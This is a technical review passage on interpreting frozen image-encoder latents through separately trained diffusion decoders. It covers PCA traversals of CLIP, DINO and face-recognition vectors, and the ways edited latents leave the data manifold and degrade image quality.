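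## Traversals of frozen encoders through decoders trained afterwards

Recognition networks, unlike image generators, need a separately trained decoder. Many different pictures may share nearly the same latent, and a decoder that returns only one picture does not show this. Diffusion models are useful here because they can generate many pictures from one latent.

### Training a diffusion model to draw from a latent

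Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built a decoder of this kind, which they called a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM). Their encoders were ResNet-50 networks that represent a photograph by 2,048 numbers. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a separate diffusion model for it on ImageNet photographs. One training step works like this:

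1. Take a photograph x and compute its latent h with the frozen encoder.
2. Add random noise ε of strength t to the photograph, which gives a noisy image xₜ.
3. Have the diffusion model predict the noise from xₜ, t and h.
4. Adjust the diffusion model, but not the encoder, to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, h, t)‖², where ε̂ is the prediction.

When the noise is strong, the noisy image xₜ contains little information about the photograph, so the model can predict the noise better by using the latent h. After training, different starting noises produce different pictures from the same h.

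Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, trained similar decoders for face-recognition networks and explained the method in terms of probabilities. A perfectly trained model draws each picture x with probability

p(x | h) ∝ p(h | x) · p(x).

The factor p(h | x) depends on the encoder and is zero unless x encodes to h. The factor p(x) is how common x is in the training data. The model therefore draws from the images that encode to h, and it draws common ones more often. A search that only adjusts pixels until they encode to h ignores p(x), so it can end at an unnatural image.

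### Reading several pictures from one latent

Bordes and colleagues interpret a latent by decoding it several times with different noise. They attribute whatever stays the same across the images to the latent. Whatever varies is missing from the latent, so the decoder must have filled it in.

Bordes and colleagues applied this rule to encoders trained without labels, such as DINO and SimCLR. The decoded pictures suggested that the latents keep information about some alterations to a photograph. Many researchers had assumed that they ignore such alterations, because training makes the latents of altered copies of one photograph similar. When Bordes and colleagues changed the object's size, removed the colour or changed the background's palette, the decoded pictures changed too. Moving the object vertically had no visible effect.

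The result depended on the layer. During training, these encoders have a small network on top, called a projector, which researchers usually discard afterwards. Pictures decoded from the projector's output varied much more, even in the animal's pose and size, so a PCA on that output could hardly find a pose direction, although a PCA on the projector's input might. Pictures from an encoder trained on class labels also varied more in background and style.

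Bordes and colleagues then encoded the generated pictures and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their latents were to each picture's latent. For DINO, the photograph that had supplied the original latent came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.00. For the encoder trained on labels, the average rank was 5.65. They explain that such an encoder gives many images of a class nearly the same latent, so a small error changes which photograph is nearest. The pictures are therefore mostly faithful to latents that come from ordinary photographs.

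### Where the reading rule can fail

A property can stay constant across the decoded pictures because of the decoder's training photographs. Kansy and colleagues trained their decoders on FFHQ, a collection of aligned face photographs, so a face would stay centred in every picture, whatever the latent contained. The training photographs can also make properties change together. When Kansy and colleagues moved a latent towards greater age, glasses appeared. The latent may specify only the age, and the decoder may add glasses because older people in FFHQ often wear them.

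Pictures drawn from the same latent can agree on a property by chance, especially when there are few of them. If the latent contains nothing about a property that has two equally common values, three pictures will still agree with probability 1/4, and seven with probability 1/64. If one value occurs in 90% of photographs, these probabilities rise to 73% and 48%. Bordes and colleagues drew three pictures per latent in the test with altered photographs and seven in their comparison of layers, so their evidence is much stronger for properties that vary widely in the training collection.

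Many diffusion decoders also use *guidance*, which exaggerates the influence of the latent. During training, the decoder sometimes receives a vector of zeros instead of the latent, so it also learns to draw without one. When it generates a picture, it uses the prediction

ε̂(xₜ, 0, t) + s·[ε̂(xₜ, h, t) − ε̂(xₜ, 0, t)],

where s = 1 means no guidance. Ideally, this draws pictures in proportion to p(x | h)ˢ · p(x)¹⁻ˢ. If half of all faces smile and a latent raises the chance of a smile to 70%, guidance with s = 2 raises it to 84%, and s = 5 raises it to 99%. A weak hint in the latent then looks like a fixed property. Kansy and colleagues measured the effect on 100 pictures for each of 50 people. Raising s from 1 to 3 reduced the variation in facial expression by 25% and in head pose by 10%.

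Researchers usually keep the noise fixed during a traversal, so that neighbouring pictures differ only because of the latent. The fixed noise may then be what keeps the background or pose the same along the row. A grid with one noise sample per row and one traversal step per column is better, because a change that appears in every row is more likely to come from the edit than from one particular noise sample.

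Variation can also come from the decoder. An RCDM trained on ImageNet was poor at redrawing the colour-coded maps that label each region of a street scene. Bordes and colleagues kept the same DINO encoder and trained a new decoder on such maps, and the new decoder redrew them almost exactly. The latents therefore contained the information, but the first decoder had not learned to use it.

An edited latent may have no pre-image. p(x | h) is then undefined, and ten pictures decoded from it may share a property only because the decoder extrapolates the same way each time.

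### Rebuilding CLIP latents from their leading components

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion decoder on CLIP latents as part of unCLIP, the system behind OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. One version of the system predicts a CLIP latent from a caption, one number at a time, and they used PCA to make the list of numbers shorter and easier to predict. Keeping 319 of the 1,024 components preserved nearly all the information, with an average mean-squared error below 1%. They attribute this partly to how they trained CLIP, which greatly reduced the number of dimensions the latents use, so other versions of CLIP may need a larger share of the components.

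They also used the components to examine the latents of a handful of photographs. They kept only the first 20 components, then 30, 40, 80 and so on up to 320, and decoded each version with the same noise. With few components, the decoded images showed roughly the right type of object. In one example, the early components seemed to specify food and perhaps a container, while later ones specified tomatoes and a bottle.

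This fits the idea that broad categories account for much of the variance in a varied collection. But the result isn't evidence about PC1 alone, because even the shortest version combined 20 components. It also doesn't show how much of each picture comes from the latent. A decoder has to draw some particular food even if the latent specifies only "food", and we can't tell from one noise sample which details the decoder added. Decoding each shortened latent with ten different noise samples would show whether the latent specified the container.

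The shortened latents are also unusual because every missing coordinate is set to its average. Few real photographs are average in hundreds of respects at once, and the decoder was trained mainly on complete latents of real photographs. One could instead fill in the missing coordinates from other photographs, much as Härkönen and colleagues randomized some coordinates of their cat generator. Whatever stayed the same across the decoded images would depend on the first k components.

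Ramesh and colleagues also found a case where decoded pictures and CLIP's predictions disagreed. For an apple with a label reading "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the correct apple variety 0.02%. But the decoder usually produced pictures of apples from this latent, and never an iPod. The prediction depends only on how well the latent matches each candidate caption, while the decoder can use the whole latent. A decoded picture therefore shows what the latent contains, which can differ from what a particular task uses.

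"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents" suggests different causes for two kinds of error. The decoder often swapped the colours of two objects, possibly because CLIP does not record which colour belongs to which object. It also drew complex scenes with little detail, possibly because it first produces a picture of only 64 × 64 pixels. Both explanations are hypotheses. Training a small classifier to predict each object's colour from the latents would test the first one without the decoder.

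### Projecting onto several components or moving along one

The unCLIP experiment projected latents onto the first k components, which replaces z with

z′ = μ + Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ [vⱼ·(z − μ)]·vⱼ.

A traversal instead keeps every coordinate except the one along the chosen component.

Suppose three components have variances 9, 4 and 1, and an image has coordinates (3, −2, 1) along them. Projecting onto the first component gives (3, 0, 0), and projecting onto the first two gives (3, −2, 0). Moving one standard deviation along the first component gives (6, −2, 1).

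Projecting an image onto the first k components shows how much of it they preserve together but, as in PCA-VAE, doesn't give any of them a separate meaning. A traversal tests one direction without showing how much of the image depends on it. For example, head pose might change along PC1 and also along ten other components.

Projection never moves a latent farther from the mean, so its typical problem is a latent that is too average. A traversal instead risks moving a coordinate outside the range found in the data.

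Comparing two successive projections is close to a traversal, because going from k − 1 to k components changes only the coordinate along vₖ, from the average to the image's own value. The steps in the unCLIP experiment added between 10 and 120 components at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a single component.

### Face-recognition vectors: age first, identity spread out

Kansy and colleagues carried out both operations on the same latents. They trained a decoder for each of five face-recognition networks (AdaFace, ArcFace, FaceNet, FROM and InsightFace), which give similar vectors to photographs of the same person and different vectors to photographs of different people. For each network, they ran PCA on the vectors of all 70,000 FFHQ photographs.

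The traversals covered the first three components for two people. PC1 seemed to change mainly the person's age, while PC2 and PC3 mixed several properties and were harder to interpret. To compare networks, Kansy and colleagues scaled each step by the length of the identity vectors. They note that large steps can leave the range of plausible vectors and cause artifacts. The same step can still be a different number of standard deviations along PC1 than along PC3, so the traversals did not test the components equally.

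Although the network was trained to tell people apart, its first component is age. With thousands of people as classes, PC1 is more likely to follow a coarse grouping than individual identity, and age provides such a grouping in a collection that includes both children and old people.

The choice of network matters too. StyleGAN2 was also trained on FFHQ, but its PC1 mostly changed apparent gender, so the training photographs can't fully explain why the two first components differ. In both studies, though, the researchers named the components by eye.

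Kansy and colleagues then projected the vectors of two people onto the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to 512 components. The first 64 were enough to keep the person recognizable for FaceNet, but they report that all 512 were necessary for AdaFace. Since they tested only powers of two, the true threshold for AdaFace could be anywhere from 257 to 512.

No single component holds a person's identity in either network. AdaFace may spread its variance more evenly than FaceNet, or its small components may matter more for recognition. These two explanations imply different eigenvalues. If the variance were perfectly even, the first 256 components would hold only half of it, and losing the rest would change the face.

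Because the later components were hard to interpret, Kansy and colleagues also computed directions from labels. For a property such as glasses, they subtracted the average vector for people without glasses from the average for people with glasses. For a continuous property such as age, they compared the lowest and highest tenths of the collection. Age and gender changed smoothly along these directions. A direction for turning the head also worked to some extent in ArcFace, FROM and InsightFace, and a direction for smiling worked over a short range in all five networks.

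The vectors contained some information about pose and expression, even though neither has anything to do with who someone is. A researcher who looked only at the first three components could have missed this information. The comparison between networks is also fairly convincing, because all the decoders were trained on the same FFHQ photographs. If a head turns with one network's vectors but not with another's, a correlation in those photographs is unlikely to be the only reason.

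### DINO vectors of celebrity faces

In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) applied the PCA method from *GANSpace* to 768-dimensional DINO latents. They trained one diffusion decoder on the celebrity portraits in CelebA and another on photographs of churches. They describe the work as preliminary.

For the portraits, they computed z′ = z + a·vₖ with a = −25 for every component. Component 3 changed forehead size, component 4 shortened the hair, component 6 changed the background colour and component 9 lengthened the hair. They concluded that the components separated properties less well than those of GANs and were harder to interpret. They did not describe component 1, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it varies with anything like class.

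Several choices make these results hard to compare with others. The step is in raw units, as in the traversals by Seifert and colleagues, so it may be much more extreme along some components than along others. A single step in one direction also doesn't show whether the effect grows steadily or reverses in the opposite direction. Some of the cleanest edits in *GANSpace* applied a component to only a few layers, which is impossible with a single DINO vector. The weaker separation may therefore come from the encoder, the decoder or the way the researchers applied the edits.

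Karthikeyan and colleagues also tested the latent space by adding random noise to the latent of a church image, z′ = z + λε, where each coordinate of ε has variance 1. The church changed, but the pictures still looked good. With Diffusion Inversion, an earlier method that learns a vector for each training image, quality dropped clearly once λ exceeded 0.4. That method was trained on a different collection of images and uses different vectors, so the same λ does not disturb both equally.

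The noise test provides little evidence about the PCA edits. Random noise in 768 dimensions has a length of about 27.7λ, which is about 11 when λ = 0.4. It reaches 25, the length of the PCA step, only when λ is about 0.9. The PCA step also lies along a single direction, whereas the noise is spread over all of them. The decoder's tendency to draw typical churches could also explain why a picture stays attractive while its content changes.

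In the other test, they moved in a straight line from the latent of one image to that of another. The images changed more smoothly than with Diffusion Inversion, where they became unrecognizable halfway, or with Stable Diffusion, where moving between two text prompts caused a sudden jump. Moving between two latents is an easier test than a traversal. If the two latents are independent draws from the collection, their midpoint has half the usual variance in every direction, so it tends to lie closer to the mean than a real latent does. A long step along one component moves away from the mean, towards the edge of the data or past it.

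They also made edits using labels. To make someone blond, they added the average latent of all blond faces to the person's latent. Making someone bald this way could also make them look male, because most bald people in CelebA are men. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of bald people and 40% of everyone else in the dataset are men. If baldness shifts a latent by b and being male shifts it by m, the difference between the two group averages is b + 0.58m, so the edit also applies more than half of the shift from female to male.

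Comparing bald men with other men would remove this term. If the edit still turned women into men, the correlation would have to come from somewhere else, such as a decoder trained on hardly any images of bald women. As Karthikeyan and colleagues describe it, their method also adds the whole average of the group, including what all faces have in common. Subtracting the average of the other faces first, as Kansy and colleagues did, avoids this.

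### Learned operators instead of fixed directions

Every traversal so far adds the same vector to any latent. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) instead learned edits whose effect depends on the latent. They used SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders related to CLIP that represent an image as a grid of 768-dimensional vectors. They trained their decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimize squared pixel error. It returns one picture per latent, so the rule of comparing several pictures doesn't apply.

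They began with an edit that is easy to make in pixels, swapping the red and blue channels. They encoded 1,024 photographs before and after the swap, which gave a pair of vectors, f and f*, for every grid position in each photograph. They then looked for the 768 × 768 matrix Q that minimizes Σ‖Qf − f*‖². They required Q to be orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths and angles, and to restore the original vector when applied twice, as a second swap restores the original photograph.

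Any such matrix divides the space into a part it leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses. If f₊ and f₋ are these parts of f, then Qf = f₊ − f₋, so the edit moves each vector by −2f₋. Suppose the reversed part were a single number, red minus blue. The edit would move a red patch from 3 to −3 and a blue patch from −3 to 3, and leave a grey patch at 0. A traversal adds the same amount to every patch, so one that moved the red patch from 3 to −3 would also move the grey patch to −6 and the blue one to −9. It therefore can't swap two colours, even if the encoder represents colour in a perfectly regular way.

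On new photographs, decoding Qf gave almost the same picture as encoding and decoding the swapped photograph. This comparison is the main strength of the design, because the swapped photograph provides both the correct latent and the decoder's picture of it, whereas a PCA edit has no such reference. An unrestricted linear fit also had most of its eigenvalues near 1 or −1, which correspond to keeping or reversing a direction, so the restrictions on Q were not responsible for this pattern.

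Allakhverdov and colleagues found linear operators for two more edits. One reduced the blue channel to 90% of its strength. Applying it repeatedly removed more blue each time, as expected, since twelve applications should leave 0.9¹², or 28%. The other added colour to black-and-white photographs. It worked well for skin, grass, sky and other things with a typical colour. The researchers take this as a sign that the encoder's space reflects knowledge about the world. Some of that knowledge may be in the operator, though, because its nearly 590,000 parameters were learned from pairs of grey and coloured images.

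Allakhverdov and colleagues point out that their decoder may draw implausible pictures when an edit produces latents unlike those in its training set. They train the decoder without any information about the edits and fit the edits without using the decoder, which prevents the decoder from learning to produce the expected result. PCA directions meet the same condition if the researcher computes them from the encoder's latents alone. This separation doesn't make the decoder more reliable on unfamiliar latents, and they leave that problem open.

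Their approach requires the researcher to know in advance which edit to look for, while PCA can help find candidate properties that nobody had thought of. Researchers could use both. If a component seems to change brightness, they can brighten real photographs, encode them and check whether every photograph's latent moves along that component by the same amount.

### Representation autoencoders

More recent decoders preserve much more of the image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) pairs a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 with a large decoder that receives the whole grid of vectors. Its reconstructions were at least as good as those of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained for reconstruction. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved them further by combining the encoder's last few layers, and concluded that frozen encoders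 already contain the fine detail. A detail lost when decoding from only the final layer may therefore still be present in the layers just below it.

*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) uses such a decoder to display a series of points in DINOv2's latent space. Its generator builds an image in stages, from the rough structure to the parts of each object, and the decoder draws every stage so that a user can inspect and edit it. The series resembles a traversal, but its points are the generator's outputs rather than steps along a principal component. *Motion Beyond Pixels* (2026) does use principal components, but to make a color map. It projects the vector at each image position onto the first three components and displays the three coordinates as red, green and blue. The map shows which regions have similar latents, but not how the picture would change if one of the coordinates changed.

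These decoders use a grid of vectors for each image, so a PCA traversal would require choosing whether to run PCA on the individual vectors or on the whole grid joined into one long vector. Adding one component to every vector in the grid could change the colour or style of the whole picture, but it would be poorly suited to moving an object from left to right. Running PCA on the joined grid allows a different change at each position. However, a 16 × 16 grid of 768-number vectors contains 196,608 numbers, while 10,000 images can define at most 10,000 components.

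The choice of decoder can also greatly affect how edited latents look. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) used different decoders on the same generated latents, which were based on the frozen encoder DINOv3-L. The latents combined seven of the encoder's layers, while the standard decoder had been trained on a combination of 23, so their average was slightly displaced from that of its training latents. The standard decoder's images scored 27.73 on a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, compared with 1.92 for a decoder trained to tolerate different combinations of layers.

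That displacement was not along a principal component, but a PCA edit also moves latents away from those the decoder was trained on. A researcher with only the standard decoder might have blamed the latents for the poor pictures. Decoding the same traversal with two independently trained decoders would help avoid this mistake.

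## How images degrade as the edit grows

A decoder learns from the latents of ordinary images, so its images tend to get worse as an edit moves a latent away from the ones it learned from. Distance only partly explains this, because a short move can end in a region where the encoder never puts latents, and a longer move in the same direction can end back in a region where it does.

### Four ways to leave the data

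An edit can make a single coordinate too large. Suppose the latents have two normally distributed coordinates with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Moving 9 units from the mean along PC1 is three standard deviations, and about one latent in 370 lies at least that far out. The same distance along PC2 is nine standard deviations, and no real collection of images is likely to contain such a latent.

A combination of coordinates can be impossible even if each value is common on its own. Suppose the latents evenly fill a diamond with corners at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The coordinates are uncorrelated, and PC1 is the horizontal axis. An edit from (0, 1.5) to (3, 1.5) moves less than two standard deviations along PC1 and keeps both coordinates within their ranges. But real latents at that height have horizontal coordinates between −1 and 1, so the edit ends well outside the diamond.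 This may be why Härkönen and colleagues could not produce an image of a masculine child.

The latents can also lie along a curve, like those of the rotating object, which formed a circle of radius 1. A straight step of length s, tangent to the circle, ends √(1 + s²) − 1 outside it, or about s²/2 for small steps. A step of 0.1 therefore misses the circle by 0.005 and a step of 1 by 0.41, an error about 80 times as large for a step ten times as long. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested straight moves on artificial latents with adjustable curvature. The results deteriorated sharply once the curvature parameter, which ranged from 0.1 to 20, exceeded about 8, and they were worse for longer moves.

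*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from a language model, where the correct result is easy to state. The researchers computed the model's average latents when it predicted numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, and again with a mean of 700. The standard deviation was 100 in both cases. They then moved latents in a straight line from the first average towards the second. When the predictions reached a mean of 500, their standard deviation was far too large. A path that followed the curve of real latents kept it close to 100.

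Finally, an edit may cross an empty gap between classes, so the images could go from good to bad and back to good. Suppose cats have latents around (−5, 0) and dogs around (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. PC1 then has a standard deviation of 5.1. Moving an average cat one standard deviation along PC1 takes it to 0.1, in the middle of the gap, and moving it two standard deviations takes it to 5.2, among the dogs. Limiting edits to the range of PC1 would not prevent this, because the worst point is almost exactly at the overall mean.

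*Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) shows images decoded on the way from cats to dogs along a straight line, an arc of a sphere and a *geodesic*, the shortest path under a chosen measure of distance. If that measure makes distances longer in empty regions, a geodesic can go around them. But if two classes are completely separate, every continuous path between them has to cross the gap.

When a researcher edits a real photograph with an image generator, the starting latent may already be off-manifold. The generator has no encoder, so the researcher usually has to search for a latent that reproduces the photograph. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020), in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, found that latents that reproduce a photograph well do not always edit well. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports that giving each StyleGAN layer its own w vector reproduces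 the photograph most accurately, but that edits then work less well than with a single w. Artefacts in an edited photograph may therefore come from the starting latent as well as from the move.

### Why distance from the mean is a weak alarm

Rejecting edited latents that lie at an unusual distance from the mean is a simple safeguard, but it can easily miss an extreme edit when the latent has hundreds of coordinates.

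StyleGAN's latents can be transformed so that their 512 coordinates are close to independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that a normal distribution describes the latents well after a simple nonlinear correction. *GAN Inversion* (2021) then describes running PCA on a million latents and rescaling each of the 512 coordinates to unit variance.

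The squared distance from the mean is R² = x₁² + … + x₅₁₂². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so R² has mean 512, variance 1,024 and standard deviation 32. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 6 adds 36 to R², just over one standard deviation. A latent that starts with the average R² of 512 ends at 548, and about 13% of unedited latents are at least that far from the mean. But a given coordinate is more than 6 from its mean in only about two latents in a billion.

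*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a formal version of this test. It flags a latent if R² exceeds the 99th percentile for normally distributed coordinates, which is about 589 when there are 512 coordinates. In the example above, the edited coordinate could reach 8.8 before the test flagged the latent.

The distance test is better at detecting many moderate changes. The same paper examined a method that repeatedly adds noise to latents and clips every coordinate to the range in the initial collection. After enough rounds, the latents were likely to fail the distance test. If all 512 coordinates were spread evenly between −3 and 3, for example, none would look extreme, but R² would average 1,536, which is 32 standard deviations too high. Limiting both the distance and the individual coordinates therefore makes sense, although neither limit would detect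 the gap between cats and dogs.

To detect impossible combinations, the researcher can measure the range of the edited coordinate among similar images only. In the diamond example, measuring only latents with a vertical coordinate near 1.5 would give the narrower limits of −1 and 1. With many coordinates, hardly any images will match on all of them, so the researcher has to choose a few to match on.

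A latent can also be unusually close to the mean. Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2021) prove in *Diamond in the rough* that normally distributed latents with many coordinates lie mostly in a thin shell around the mean. With 512 coordinates, their average distance from the mean is about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Hardly any latents lie near the mean, but pictures decoded from there often look good, so an unusual distance doesn't always produce a bad picture.

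### Density scores along a pose edit

Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, instead measured how close a latent is to many reference latents. Their latent density score is

D(z) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where z₁, …, z_N are the reference latents and σ sets how far away a latent can be and still count. They used σ = 20 and 60,000 reference latents, and scored 20,000 random latents for each of several image generators. For StyleGAN2, the reference latents were w vectors from random inputs.

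They also moved a StyleGAN2 latent along a direction for head pose and computed the score at each step. Faces with low scores had visible artefacts, and those with high scores looked better. The evidence is a set of example faces with their scores, so it doesn't establish a cutoff that other researchers could use.

Other tests supported a link with quality, though not a strong one. Eleven of 12 people found a set of nine high-scoring images more realistic than a set of nine low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues also used a realism score, which measures how close an image lies to real images in a classifier's feature space. It averaged 1.065 for the 200 images with the highest density and 1.053 for the top 1,000. For microscope images of breast tissue, the low-density images were mostly blank but looked no worse, probably because blank images are easy to generate.

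The density score shares a weakness with distance from the mean. For the 512 coordinates in the earlier example, averaging over many reference latents gives

D(z) ≈ [σ²/(σ² + 1)]²⁵⁶ · exp(−R²/(2(σ² + 1))),

which depends on z only through R². With σ = 20, moving one coordinate from 0 to 6 lowers the score by about 4%, no more than the ordinary variation between latents. StyleGAN's unscaled w vectors have unequal variances, so the score will respond more to an extreme move along PC1 than along a component with little variance.

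A large σ can also hide a gap between classes. In the cat and dog example, σ = 20 gives the middle of the gap a score of 0.97 and the centre of each class 0.94, so the empty region looks slightly denser than the classes themselves. With σ = 1, the score in the gap is close to zero. Xu and colleagues found that a smaller σ selected more varied images, which is consistent with this. But with hundreds of coordinates, a very small σ leaves almost no reference latents close enough to affect the score.

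A density threshold should reject only unusually low values, because even the images with the highest density may be unrealistic. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models assign the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training photographs included no cartoons. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that another kind of generative model assigned high likelihood to sketches, which are rare in its training data. Both papers studied a model's own estimate of density, which can differ from the density of nearby examples.

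The main drawback of a density threshold is that it favours common images. Xu and colleagues warn that images from large groups tend to score higher than images from minorities, such as rare animals. A traversal from a rare image might therefore stop sooner, even if the decoder could still produce good images.

### Large moves inside and outside the trained region

*Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (Harada, Aihara and Sakai, 2023) limits each move according to which points StyleGAN's small mapping network can reach. This network M turns z into w, and its Jacobian matrix J describes how w responds to small changes in z. The singular value decomposition J = USVᵀ gives perpendicular directions uᵢ in the space of w and a number sᵢ for each. When sᵢ is large, a small change in z can move w a long way along uᵢ.

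At every step, the method splits the intended move into parts along the directions uᵢ and clips each part to between −αsᵢ and αsᵢ, where α sets the overall limit. It then makes the corresponding change in z and computes the new w with the mapping network M, so M can produce every point on the path.

Clipping also changes the direction of the edit. Suppose the intended move is (3, 3), with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 0.1 and α = 1. Clipping reduces it to (2, 0.1), so its angle from the first axis falls from 45 degrees to about 3. The edit now runs mostly along the first direction, where the mapping network's outputs vary more, and loses almost all of its change along the second.

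Harada and colleagues tested this on six combinations of generator and image collection, covering landscapes, butterflies, faces, paintings and cats. For each, they chose 1,000 random pairs of a starting latent and a target direction and took 500 steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images using the features of a classifier:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

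Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two collections' features, and C₁ and C₂ are the covariances of those features. A lower value means the generated images, as a group, are more like the real ones.

By the end, straight paths and paths made of random steps no longer gave realistic pictures. The clipped paths still did and had a lower FID, as did Iterative Curve-Traversal, an earlier method that follows only one of the directions uᵢ at a time. The clipped paths moved towards the target more efficiently than Iterative Curve-Traversal, but gradually turned away from the target.

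On landscapes, each unclipped step was 2 units long, so a straight path covered 1,000 units, far more than the total distance of 3 used in an earlier face-editing study. The clipped paths were also shorter, which may explain part of their advantage. Comparing images at the same distance from the start would show how much the choice of direction contributed.

Doubling the limit to α = 2 made FID worse at first. The landscape pictures had become hazy and colourless after 50 steps, but later steps restored their colour and variety. Harada and colleagues infer that the latents had returned to the trained region, so a good final picture is not evidence that the whole path stayed in that region.

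The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds per step for StyleGAN2 on an A100 GPU, or about 47 seconds for 500 steps. The method also requires the mapping network and the z behind each latent, which is a more serious limitation for studies of frozen encoders. A recognition encoder has no mapping network or z, so the researcher would need another way to describe where real latents lie.

### Quality can rise before it falls

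Wen and colleagues found paths along which pictures improved before they got worse. They used the face generator PGAN, which scales each latent to the radius of the thin shell. For each generated face, they searched for another latent that gave nearly the same picture. The two latents were on average 25 units apart, while unrelated latents on this sphere are typically about 32 apart. A large move can therefore leave a picture almost unchanged, although random moves of the same length changed the face dramatically.

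Wen and colleagues then continued from the first latent through the second, returning to the sphere after every step. The faces became clearer and kept most of their attributes until they reached what the researchers call a protoimage, which resembles an average face. Past the protoimage, the identity changed and the image quality fell again.

FID improved slightly. For PGAN on CelebA, it fell from 12.09 to 11.69 at the best point on the path. The usual method, which restricts latents to more typical values, reached 11.84. On churches, FID fell from 10.70 to 10.56. The researchers chose the best of several points each time, so part of the gain may come from selection.

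Protoimages also took on the attributes of the majority. All the CelebA protoimages were female, and all those from the church collection were white churches. As a traversal approaches a protoimage, the images can look more realistic because they lose what was unusual about the starting image, so good image quality at a particular step doesn't show that the direction has a clear meaning.

### Curved paths from local geometry

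When a straight line leaves the region the data covers, the researcher can take short steps and recompute the direction after each one. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) introduced a method that does this, Iterative Curve-Traversal, which is the earlier method in Harada and colleagues' comparison. At the start of each step, it finds the mapping network's main directions and picks the one most similar to the previous direction.

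In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022) chose each step to change one feature, such as hair, while keeping another, such as identity, fixed. A small latent step δ changes the first feature by J_cδ and the second by J_fδ, where J_c and J_f are the Jacobian matrices of the two features. The method makes ‖J_cδ‖ as large as possible while keeping ‖J_fδ‖ close to zero.

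In a test on StyleGAN2 faces, paths that recomputed the allowed directions at every step changed identity less than straight paths did, according to the face-recognition network ArcFace, while changing hair or facial landmarks by about as much. Each method generated five paths of five steps from each of 50 starting faces. The result is evidence for nonlinear paths when a feature has many dimensions, as identity does. For age, pose, smile and gender, the recomputing method was roughly comparable to fixed directions but failed more often, particularly for gender.

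Recomputing the path did not prevent artefacts. In pictures of living rooms, they became more visible further from the starting point, and the object that was supposed to stay fixed often moved slightly. The pictures also changed in sudden jumps, which Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to discontinuities in the latent space. The method also takes a lot of computation, because estimating the Jacobian matrices for 512 coordinates requires 1,025 evaluations of each feature at every step.

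Diffusion models can also be used to find curved paths, because the denoising directions they learn depend on where the data lie. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses these directions to define a geodesic between two images. Computing the geodesic on clean images gave poor results, probably because the model had memorized individual photographs. The method therefore adds noise to both images, finds the geodesic between the noisy versions, and then removes the noise.

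*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) tested a related method on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Part of the evaluation used nine intermediate images for each of 50 image pairs. The geodesic paths kept finer detail than straight or spherical ones. The paper notes that none of its four main measures directly tests whether a path stays near the data, so it also compared generated frames with real video frames.

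Evidence from language models also suggests that curved paths can be closer than straight ones to what a network uses. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curve to latents for days of the week, then searched for latents that produced a natural sequence of outputs. The path through those latents matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for a straight line.

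Image encoders that scale every latent to length 1 place them all on a sphere, so part of the curvature is known in advance. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) point out in *DiRGeo* that a straight step between two points on this sphere always starts slightly inwards. Multiplying a step from latent z by I − zzᵀ removes the part along z, and rescaling the edited latent to length 1 returns it to the sphere. But real latents may cover only a small part of the sphere, so this correction doesn't guarantee that the edited latent is realistic.

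Unlike the original traversal, a curved path also doesn't test what PC1 represents, because its direction changes at every step. If the head turns smoothly along the path, this shows only that the decoder can follow a continuous change in pose.

### Measuring realism and fidelity separately

An image can look realistic without showing the intended edit, or show the edit clearly despite obvious artefacts. Most measures in these experiments assess either realism or the presence of the edit, but not both.

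| Measure | What it compares | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Features of generated and real collections | Realism and variety of the collection |
| Realism score or human choice | Individual images or small sets | Realism |
| Latent density score | An edited latent with reference latents | How common the latent is, and realism only indirectly |
| Change in hair or landmarks | Images before and after the edit | Fidelity, by whether the intended property changed |
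| Change in ArcFace identity | Face vectors before and after the edit | Fidelity, by whether identity stayed fixed |
| Angle to the target direction | Actual and intended moves in latent space | Fidelity to the latent edit |

FID can be misleading in a traversal even as a measure of realism. If every face turns to the left, the collection will differ from ordinary photographs and FID may rise, although each picture looks real. FID would be better for a path that returned every face to its original pose, even though the edit would have failed.

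### Projecting an edited latent back to the data

Another remedy is to move the latent in a straight line, then replace the result with a nearby, more typical latent. This can improve the image but can also remove the change the researcher wanted to test.

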